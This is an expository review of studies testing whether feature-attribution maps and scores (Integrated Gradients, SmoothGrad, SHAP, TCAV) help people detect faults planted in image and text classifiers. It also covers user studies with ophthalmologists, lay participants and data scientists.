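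The researchers compared the attribution maps for 190 images with two ideal maps, using SSIM, an image similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The first ideal map gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal, and IG scored 0.70 against it. The second weights the background by the method's own scores for the same background without an animal, and IG scored 0.85 against it. A map of random noise scored close to zero.

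The weighted map is the fairer standard because a network can recognize a sky from a few patches, and a correct attribution would then leave the rest blank. The squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.06 against the plain mask but 0.89 against the weighted map. These scores show that the attribution maps mark the background, but the comparison included only the faulty network, so it doesn't establish whether a sound network's maps would look different.

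### Wrong labels, random weights and unfamiliar inputs

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 percent of the training images. They compared the map for a mislabeled image with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so someone looking at the maps would probably not notice the wrong label.

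Some of this similarity may be correct. The network's accuracy on its training images was 93.2 percent. If this was measured against the flipped labels, the network could have failed to learn up to two thirds of them. When it still classifies an image of a bird as a bird despite the label "dog", the two maps should look alike.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study, thought the maps explained the wrong quantity. The reviewer argued that to find out why a network misclassifies an image, one should explain its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. One can also rank the training images by how strongly each affects the network's loss on the misclassified image. Adebayo and colleagues tried this on 50 mislabeled images and had to check 11 percent of the training set on average.

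To create the parameter fault, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. The attribution maps from Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed, as in the 2018 randomization tests.

For the test-time fault, they gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothes. IG's maps had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.70, but the rank correlation of their pixel scores was 0.00. An engineer would see the outline of a shirt in every case, partly because of the black baseline, which had a similar effect on the handwritten digits that Sundararajan and Taly examined.

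### What 54 testers made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. Over 80 percent of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog breed classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready for sale. Each participant saw gradient, SmoothGrad and IG maps for every model, but only one kind of map for any given set of pictures.

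The table gives median ratings, with means in brackets where the study reports them. The accuracies come from *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022).

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 91.0 | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Each breed always on its own background | 99.1 | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
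| Trained on random labels | 11.8 | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

(A median of 2 is impossible with a mean of 1.31, because at least half the ratings would have to be 2 or more. The last two medians in the bottom row are probably swapped.)

Participants also rejected a model with a randomized top layer and a sound model that had to classify breeds it had never seen. In these cases, and for the model trained on random labels, they mostly cited the model's wrong predictions as their reason. The study's main conclusion, based on these answers, is that people rely on predictions and not on attributions.

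But the predictions made those faults obvious. The model with the random top layer was right 9.8 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten breeds, so people could reject it without a heat map. Participants could also give only one reason. The NeurIPS reviewer who pointed this out suggested showing only correct predictions, so that participants couldn't detect the fault from the labels.

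The background fault comes close to such a test, because that model's predictions were nearly all correct on pictures with the planted backgrounds. Its mean rating was lower than the sound model's by 1.5 points with gradient maps and 1.8 points with SmoothGrad. Most participants said the maps didn't highlight what they expected. So these maps may have helped, though some people recommended the model anyway. The pictures themselves could also have made participants suspicious, since they showed Newfoundlands on sand dunes and chihuahuas against blue sky, and nobody rated the model without seeing maps.

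IG did not help at all. With its maps, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the study, which is that most people can recognize a wrong dog breed. People might rely more on attributions for tasks they don't know, such as medical diagnosis, where few can recognize a wrong answer.

### Signals that nobody has mentioned

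The researchers in the background experiment knew where to look, but in 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the engineer doesn't. They used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of development, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of dogs. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, each added to only one class.

To check that a network relied on a signal, they computed a spurious score:

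1. Take the images that don't contain the signal and that the network assigns to some other class.
2. Add the signal to them.
3. Count the share that the network now assigns to the signal's class.

A network counted as faulty if the share was above 0.85 for a planted signal, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They then compared maps in four ways. The table lists IG's average SSIM for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

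| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal | The faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an image without the signal | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 |
| False alarm | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an image with the signal | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 |
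| False alarm against the ideal | The sound network's map of an image with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | Not reported |

IG detected a tag in the image but largely failed to detect the blurred background. This makes sense because a heat map shows where the evidence is, and a blurred background covers most of the image without forming a recognizable object.

The false alarms are a serious problem. For dogs, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.79 to the ideal map, but the sound network's maps reached 0.77. A highlighted tag is therefore almost no help in telling which network produced the map. IG's black baseline probably contributes, since it favors bright pixels such as those of a white tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness, also concludes that explanations follow how salient a feature is rather than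 how informative it is for the task.

Some of these alarms may be accurate, however. A "sound" network can still change its answer on up to 10 percent of images when someone adds the tag, and its class scores can move without changing the answer. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) suggests the same for audio. It planted coughs in recordings used to train an emotion classifier, and the explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. For a model trained on the original recordings, the explanation of a happy clip focused on the word "great" but also gave the cough some importance. The paper considers this reasonable, because the model's training data probably contained very few coughs and the coughs affected its scores somewhat.

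### What would two sound models score?

The cause-for-concern measure is meant to show whether an engineer could notice an unknown fault from ordinary images. A high value means the faulty network's maps look like a sound network's, which makes the fault hard to notice. IG's values for the tag are low, at 0.35 to 0.39, and an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity in the study's guide. So the maps of faulty and sound networks differ even when the tag isn't in the picture.

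Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. Because the false-alarm values are higher than the cause-for-concern values, they infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a real fault. This doesn't follow, because a low cause-for-concern value is a good result for a method.

Their conclusion could still be right, because a difference between maps doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights also produce different maps. A similarity of 0.37 between a faulty and a sound network is ordinary variation if two sound networks typically score about the same, but abnormal if they typically score 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have computed the typical similarity between sound networks, but their tables don't include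 it. The engineer in their example also has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, make a related criticism and propose a replacement. They applied the measures to heat maps of pure noise and got a cause-for-concern value of 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity below 0.0003 for two random images. Differences in how the maps were scaled probably explain the gap, because SSIM's formula contains constants that push the result toward 1 when the images have little contrast. Whatever the cause, an SSIM value is hard to interpret without a baseline for the same kind of map.

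Their own method asks whether a computer can recognize a faulty network from its maps:

1. Train 100 faulty and 100 sound networks, each from different random weights.
2. Compute maps with 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a single map whether the network was faulty.
3. Test the classifier on maps from the other 30 networks of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance. Because the test networks are new, the score can be raised only by something that faulty networks have in common, not by differences between individual networks. Maps of pure noise scored 0.512.

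Cardozo and colleagues tested IG on two collections of computer-drawn shapes, in which they planted a square, a stripe or noise covering the whole image. The table shows scores for images without the planted signal.

| Images without the signal | Square | Stripe | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat shapes, signal's class | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Flat shapes, other classes | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
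| Colored 3D shapes, signal's class | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colored 3D shapes, other classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

IG's maps therefore contain information about a fault whose signal isn't in the image. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see this information, and that maps of the 3D shapes from unrelated classes show no obvious sign of the fault, but they didn't test this on participants.

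The result is convincing evidence against the claim that the maps contain nothing useful, but it doesn't give the engineer a usable tool. The classifier trained on 70 networks with exactly the signal it later had to detect. An engineer who can plant the right signal in 70 networks already knows what to look for, and could add it to a few images and run her own network on them. These experiments don't show whether a classifier trained on tags and stripes would recognize a network that relies on something else, which would be more useful to know.

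*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also uses statistics instead of judging single maps. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution scores over a whole dataset, and compares the rankings of three models. Permutation tests then show whether the rankings differ more than they would by chance. This deals with the missing baseline, but the engineer still needs other models to compare against.

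### Two hundred people, half of them warned

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also included 200 participants. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Only some participants learned that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation, or predictions alone, and rated whether they would recommend the model, again from 1 to 5.

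The attribution method was SmoothGrad, so the results don't directly apply to IG. The second kind of explanation was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images, such as images with a hospital tag. The third kind listed the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Median rating | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
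| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues count a model as rejected only when the rating is clearly negative. By this standard, no explanation helped people who had not been warned, and only TCAV helped those who had.

Comparing the columns gives a slightly better picture of attributions. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, which is the same gap as for TCAV. People who saw only predictions rated the faulty model no lower than the sound one. SmoothGrad may therefore have made people doubt the model without convincing them to reject it. That would be a failure if the company sold the model anyway, but a rating of 3 could be enough to make an engineer run another test.

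TCAV succeeded because its output is a bar chart of named concepts, and a reader who knows about spurious signals can hardly miss a bar for the tag. But someone first has to think of the tag and collect images of it. In the same study, TCAV scores for medically relevant concepts alone didn't reveal the fault.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attribution maps on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with that signal. A map for another class may not show the signal.

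### When the signal is absent from the picture

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the unknown signal is not visible in the images the engineer inspects. This is realistic if she has only the network and some new X-rays. But a network can learn a tag only if the tag occurs in its training data, so if she has access to those data, she can compute maps for training images and has a fair chance of seeing the tag highlighted, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs.

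Examining a misclassified image may not reveal why the model got it wrong. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognize sheep by a red patch planted in the training images, and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM can't reveal the cause from such a photograph, because the patch isn't there. The paper's method, which finds the training images that most influenced the prediction and scores their pixels, highlighted the patch.

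IG could also reveal a missing patch, given a suitable baseline. Suppose the patch always sits in the same place, p is 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and the model's score for "cow" is 1 − p. A sheep without the patch then gets a cow score of 1. With a black baseline, p doesn't change, so its attribution is zero. If the baseline is instead a training image of a sheep with the patch, p goes from 1 to 0 and its attribution is +1. Expected Gradients averages over training images, so if half of them contain the patch, the patch's location gets an attribution of +0.5. The map would then highlight an apparently empty spot, which should prompt an engineer to investigate. The 2022 study didn't test Expected Gradients, but doing so would be a natural extension.

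Attributions for language models are similarly weak at detecting missing evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, pairs of texts that differed in a known way. Attributions to the model's internal features recovered inserted signs of sentiment with an AUC of 0.792, but deleted ones with an AUC of 0.520, hardly better than chance.

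### Shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in film reviews and in comments labeled as toxic or harmless. They tested three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- Two words determine the label by their order.

The last two imitate real faults. Film review classifiers are known to use phrases such as "3 out of 10", in which no single word reveals the rating.

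They added enough examples with the shortcut to make each dataset 20 percent larger. On test texts whose label depended only on the shortcut, models trained on the enlarged datasets were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50 percent accurate. This shows that the first group of models used the shortcut and that nothing else in those texts would have helped them predict the label.

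Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of an explanation's top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. They counted the top word when the shortcut was a single word and the top two when it was a pair. They tested BERT, which is an early transformer, and an LSTM, which is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. They applied IG to the score before the final sigmoid. The table averages their published results over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

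| Method | LSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| IG, padding token as baseline | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| IG, unknown-word token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) as baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.85 | 0.83 |

IG was the best of these methods for the LSTM, but the gradient length, a much simpler method, did far better for BERT. The gradient length has no sign, so it can show that a word matters but not which label the word supports. Explaining the probability instead of the score generally made IG worse on BERT with the mask baseline, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped.

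With a zero baseline, IG on BERT had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases. A likely reason is that BERT first rescales its embeddings to a standard size. Shrinking them all toward zero then leaves the output unchanged until they almost vanish, and the gradient along the way is a multiple of the gradient at the input, so IG ranks the words as gradient times input does. A completeness check would expose the problem, because the computed scores would add up to roughly zero however much the output changed.

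Before trusting a method, it makes sense to test it on a shortcut planted in one's own model and data. The ranking of methods may not carry over to a chat model, because each result comes from a single training run and both models are tiny by current standards. The choice of shortcut also matters. For the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision when the shortcut was a single word in film reviews, but only 0.76 or 0.35, depending on the dataset, when a second word had to be present.

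Recent work looks for shortcuts more directly. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found that shortcuts change what a classifier's attention heads attend to and how those heads affect the predicted label. Its method, Head-based Token Attribution, identifies the heads involved and divides their effect among the words. *UNMASK* (2026) at first uses no heat maps, only training texts that contain a suspected cue but have a true label that contradicts it. If the model predicts the cue's usual label significantly more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, the method tests the cue further with edited texts. This search needs a list of suspected cues, and it can't work for a signal that never contradicts the label, because there are no such texts to count.

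### Which faults the evidence covers

| Planted fault | What the attributions showed | What people did | More direct check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background tied to the class | IG's maps marked the background | Rated the model lower than a sound one with gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but not with IG | Test on backgrounds alone |
| Tag, present in the image | IG marked it, but often did so for sound networks too | With SmoothGrad, were doubtful but didn't reject the model, even after a warning | Add or cover the tag |
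| Tag or similar mark, absent from the image | A trained classifier could detect the fault from IG's maps of simple shapes | No test with images known to lack the signal | Compute maps for training images |
| Blurred background | IG largely missed it | No separate result | Blur the background of other images |
| Wrong training labels | Maps looked like those for correct labels | Rejected a model trained on random labels because of its predictions | Rank training examples by influence |
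| Randomized weights | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly reacted | Rejected the model because of its predictions | Measure accuracy |
| Unfamiliar inputs | IG's maps looked similar, but their pixel rankings were unrelated | Rejected the model because of its predictions | Compare the inputs with the training data |
| Shortcut words | IG found most of them in an LSTM, and fewer in BERT | No test with people | Insert the words into other texts |

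## Studies of people using attributions

Adebayo and colleagues asked participants in their two planted-fault studies whether they would recommend a model. Other researchers have tested whether people can predict a model's answers or do a job better with its help. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

Suppose the arthritis network classifies 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and a doctor working alone classifies 80 correctly. If she copies the network every time, her decisions improve, but she catches none of its ten mistakes. An engineer who learns that the network outputs "arthritis" for every X-ray with the hospital's tag can predict many of its outputs, but he still has to recognize that the tag is not a sign of disease. Someone who has found that fault may be no better at predicting the network's output for an X-ray without a tag.

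### Eye doctors with IG maps

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether IG helps doctors decide. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They worked unaided, with a network's probabilities for each grade of the disease, or with those probabilities and an IG heat map. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with moderate or worse disease whom the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they correctly cleared.

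| Help | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.4 | 96.6 |
| Predicted grades | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Predicted grades and IG map | 88.7 | 95.5 |

The predicted grades account for 8.1 points of the 9.3-point rise in sensitivity. Without the middle row, one would credit the whole rise to the maps. If 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate or worse disease, adding the maps finds about one more of them and causes about five more false alarms. Both differences are small compared with the confidence intervals.

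Doctors who had both grades and maps became more accurate for patients with retinopathy but less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). A likely reason for the drop is that a heat map always has a brightest spot, even for a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake that spot for a lesion. Both kinds of help also slowed grading, although the doctors sped up with practice, especially when they had maps.

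The best evidence for the maps comes from *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which describes a version of the study with nine doctors and 1,804 images. For eyes with disease, the doctors chose the exact grade 47.5 percent of the time on their own, 56.9 percent with predicted grades, and 61.5 percent with both predicted grades and maps. The network alone chose it 57.5 percent of the time. The gain from adding maps is within the margins of error, about 5.5 points either way. But the extra benefit appeared where one would expect it, in diseased eyes when the network was unsure, in poor photographs, and in advanced cases with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. A map can draw a doctor's attention to a small mark that she would recognize once she looked at it.

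Much of the doctors' improvement didn't require an attribution map. In Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms*, Ehsan Rahimy, one of the researchers, says that general ophthalmologists rose to the network's level with either kind of help, while retina specialists, who had started at that level, rose above it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) gives two examples of patients whom the network helped, and in both the doctors saw only the predicted grades. In one, the network rated "no disease" most likely but gave some probability to "moderate", the correct grade. Two of three unaided doctors missed the disease, while all three who saw the probabilities got it right.

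*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that maps can make graders more accurate and confident but also slower. It describes a later screening system that groups IG's high-scoring pixels and draws circles around them, but only when it predicts disease. This spares most healthy patients the harm that Sayres and colleagues found, though the system still draws circles for healthy patients it wrongly flags.

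### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to spot a classifier's wrong answers. Each participant saw 30 test photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, a map from a method that searches for the most influential region (Extremal Perturbation), a map of the most eye-catching object, or the three most similar training images with the same label. The map of the most eye-catching object came from a separate network and did not depend on the classifier.

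| Shown besides label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday photographs (%) | Accuracy, dog breeds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Similar training images helped people most on everyday photographs. On dog breeds, people shown either similar training images or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the network's confidence. The dog scores are low partly because of the test images. The network mislabeled two thirds of them, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had slightly altered the photographs to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, which is higher than any group's score on dogs. People who saw explanations mostly accepted more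 labels, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

The results for heat maps look better if the altered photographs are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday photographs, a simple rule that accepts confident predictions was right 80.8 percent of the time, people with confidence scores 84.8 percent, and people with heat maps up to 88.8 percent. But all three kinds of map, including the one that ignored the classifier, beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points, so most of the gain can't have come from learning what the classifier used. People may have looked more carefully at the object.

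An attribution map highlights the bird in a photograph whether the model's label is right or wrong. If the model mislabels the bird as a lorikeet, three training images of lorikeets let a person see that the bird in the photograph has different colors. Nguyen and colleagues also found higher accuracy with training images in a study of 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 percent of the time, and the six who used training images were right 77 percent of the time. The study had few participants and no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered the researchers.

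The main study excluded IG because, in a pilot, its maps looked too noisy to be useful. The paper also cites an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which IG maps didn't significantly improve people's guesses of a person's age from a photograph. Results outside images have been more favorable. Nguyen and colleagues list studies in which attributions helped people classify texts, detect fake reviews and predict dangerously low blood oxygen from medical tables. In one of the text studies, by Bansal and colleagues, accuracy rose because explanations made people accept the model's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. This improves accuracy while the model is better than the person, but someone debugging a model needs to recognize its wrong answers.

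### Guessing and changing a model's answer

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to edit a model's input as well as predict its output. The models separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with nearly 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 60 percent for people. The 173 participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review conveyed about the stay. Everyone, including the control group, saw the model's new confidence after each edit. The explanation groups also saw highlighted words after each guess in the 20 practice reviews, but not in the 10 test reviews.

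For BERT, the results were:

| Shown during practice | Answers guessed correctly (%) | Answers flipped in practice (%) | Answers flipped in test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| IG | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Coefficients of a linear imitator | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a list of 40 telltale words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

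No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. IG did help them flip BERT's answers while the highlights were visible. This is one of the better results for the method, since an engineer would have the scores in front of her while debugging. The advantage disappeared in the test, so participants hadn't learned much about BERT that they could apply to a new review.

People followed the highlights even when the highlights didn't help them. With LIME, 67 percent of the first words people replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 51 percent for IG. But the LIME group flipped no more answers than the control group.

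The linear imitator is a simple model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other reviews. It agreed with BERT 88 percent of the time, and the word list came from its largest coefficients. People who had this list became by far the best at changing BERT's answers, but they guessed those answers correctly slightly less often than the control group. The list probably helped because it describes BERT's behavior across thousands of reviews, whereas an IG map explains its answer on one. This supports the advice to aggregate scores before forming a hypothesis, although nobody in the experiment received a word list made from IG scores.

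When the model itself was linear, people who saw its coefficients flipped 37 percent of its answers during the practice phase, compared with 8 percent for people who did not see them. In the test phase, the first group lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points and the second by 5.9. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the 95 percent interval in their regression runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so it is uncertain whether the benefit lasted.

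Arora and colleagues summarize a study of house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but couldn't correct its mistakes.

### Choosing the better of two models

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment in which 796 online workers compared two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate. In each of ten rounds, participants saw both models' feature scores for one listing and chose the model they thought was more accurate. The control group saw random scores instead.

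| Scores shown | 19 numeric features (% correct) | With eight more features, mostly categories (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Ridge and lasso are two kinds of linear regression that keep coefficients small. The most encouraging result is SHAP's 69.5 percent, which is 9 points above the placebo, but its lead on the other dataset was only 3 points. On the larger set of features, the ridge coefficients led to worse choices than random scores did, so a real explanation can be worse than a fake one.

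Random scores should have led people to the right choice 50 percent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people without useful scores chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown. That strategy was right in six of ten rounds for the larger set of features and five of ten for the smaller. Without the placebo, SHAP's advantage would have looked twice as large. An engineer could find the better model without scores by running both on a few hundred New York listings.

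### What engineers do with attributions at work

In their interviews, Bhatt and colleagues learned of a fault that engineers had encountered at work. A company that reads drivers' facial expressions from video had trained two networks on the same videos, one to detect smiles and the other to detect raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the second network also used the mouth. Since people usually raise their cheeks when they smile, the network could do well without using the cheeks. The engineers found the maps useful for small datasets, where they could examine false alarms one by one. They couldn't do this for 100 million frames, and averaging pixel scores across frames was meaningless. They considered clustering the maps, but people would still have had to label the clusters.

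Engineers at another organization ranked the words of a misclassified post by gradient, then changed the top words until the label flipped, to see how few changes were enough. A third organization used IG to show content moderators which words had led a model to flag a review, to support their decisions rather than to find faults in the model.

These accounts show that engineers find attributions useful, but interviews have no control group. Organizations generally considered an explanation correct if it agreed with the judgment of experts in the field. One company that explains credit models found that LIME's explanations didn't match human intuition, and its clients' risk analysts checked whether a model used the same features a person would. Comparing explanations with human judgment can expose an absurd model, but it can also lead an engineer to reject an accurate explanation because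 the model's behavior is strange, or to approve a model because its explanation looks familiar.

### Trusting the chart

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, each of which the user can plot. The researchers had built common problems into the data and asked questions that pointed toward those problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values.

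| Problem | Participants who noticed |
| --- | --- |
| The model learned from 1994 data | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve it | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |
| One employer type under three names | 1 of 11 |

Most participants noticed two of the problems, but those hardly require a chart to find. They noticed the other four in 11 of 44 chances, even though any sign of suspicion counted as success. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One chart clearly showed a fault, with age 38 having the strongest positive effect on income, but a participant who saw this couldn't say why and decided that it made sense.

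Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw altered charts that paired the largest scores with the names of the least important features. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds gave it a favorable rating. More experienced participants were less inclined to do so when the charts were altered. Neither part of the research included a group without explanations, so although people missed faults while using these tools, we don't know whether they would have found more without them.

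Experience can also lead people to ignore a useful chart. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP on *Titanic* passenger records. Novices treated the scores as the truth about the data. Experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the SHAP charts and often wrote their own code instead. When a chart suggested that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, several experts blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognized that the chart had exposed a problem in the data or the model.

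Novices scored 80.9 percent and experts 74.2 percent on ten questions about the model's outputs. The difference is less than one question, and the sample was small with widely varying scores, so it could easily be due to chance. The questions tested how well people read the charts, not whether they could find a fault.

### Explaining prompts to their authors

There is less evidence on users for language models. Ten people tried CafGa, the tool that lets users group the words of a prompt before computing Shapley values. Six had experience with machine learning, and none had used attributions before. On a scale from 1 to 7, the six rated the tool 5.8 for helping them understand the language model and 5.0 for ease of use. The other four found it more helpful (6.3) but harder to use (3.0).

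Boyle and colleagues didn't test whether these users could predict the model's answers or notice when it answered for the wrong reason. Their worked example, about the restaurant that serves only raw meat, ends with a developer satisfied that the model reasoned correctly. But Kaur and colleagues recorded high confidence among people who missed most of the faults, so a feeling of understanding is weak evidence that someone understands the model. A simple improvement would be to give users some prompts in which the model gets the right answer from an irrelevant phrase, and count how many they catch.

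### Other people's models, for an hour

Almost no one in these experiments was debugging their own model. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed had the most relevant jobs, but the researchers had trained the model and prepared the data. The survey took about 44 minutes, the sessions with SHAP in 2026 about 68 minutes, and the hotel review task 90 minutes. An engineer who had filled in the missing ages herself would probably recognize a jump at age 38 immediately. She might also be more attached to the model and quicker to excuse it, so the experiments could either underestimate or overestimate how well people debug their own models.

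People could also do many of the tasks nearly as well without attributions. They can usually spot a wrong label on an everyday photograph by looking at the object, as Adebayo and colleagues' participants could with a wrong dog breed. A plain chart of high earners' ages would show the spike at 38. Attributions could help more when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, but few of these studies tested that.

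The most relevant comparison for an engineer is between running the model with and without attributions. The practice phase of the hotel review study comes close, because the control group could also edit reviews and rerun the model. In that phase, people with IG highlights flipped more of the model's answers than the control group did. But they were trying to fool the model, and nobody asked them what was wrong with it.
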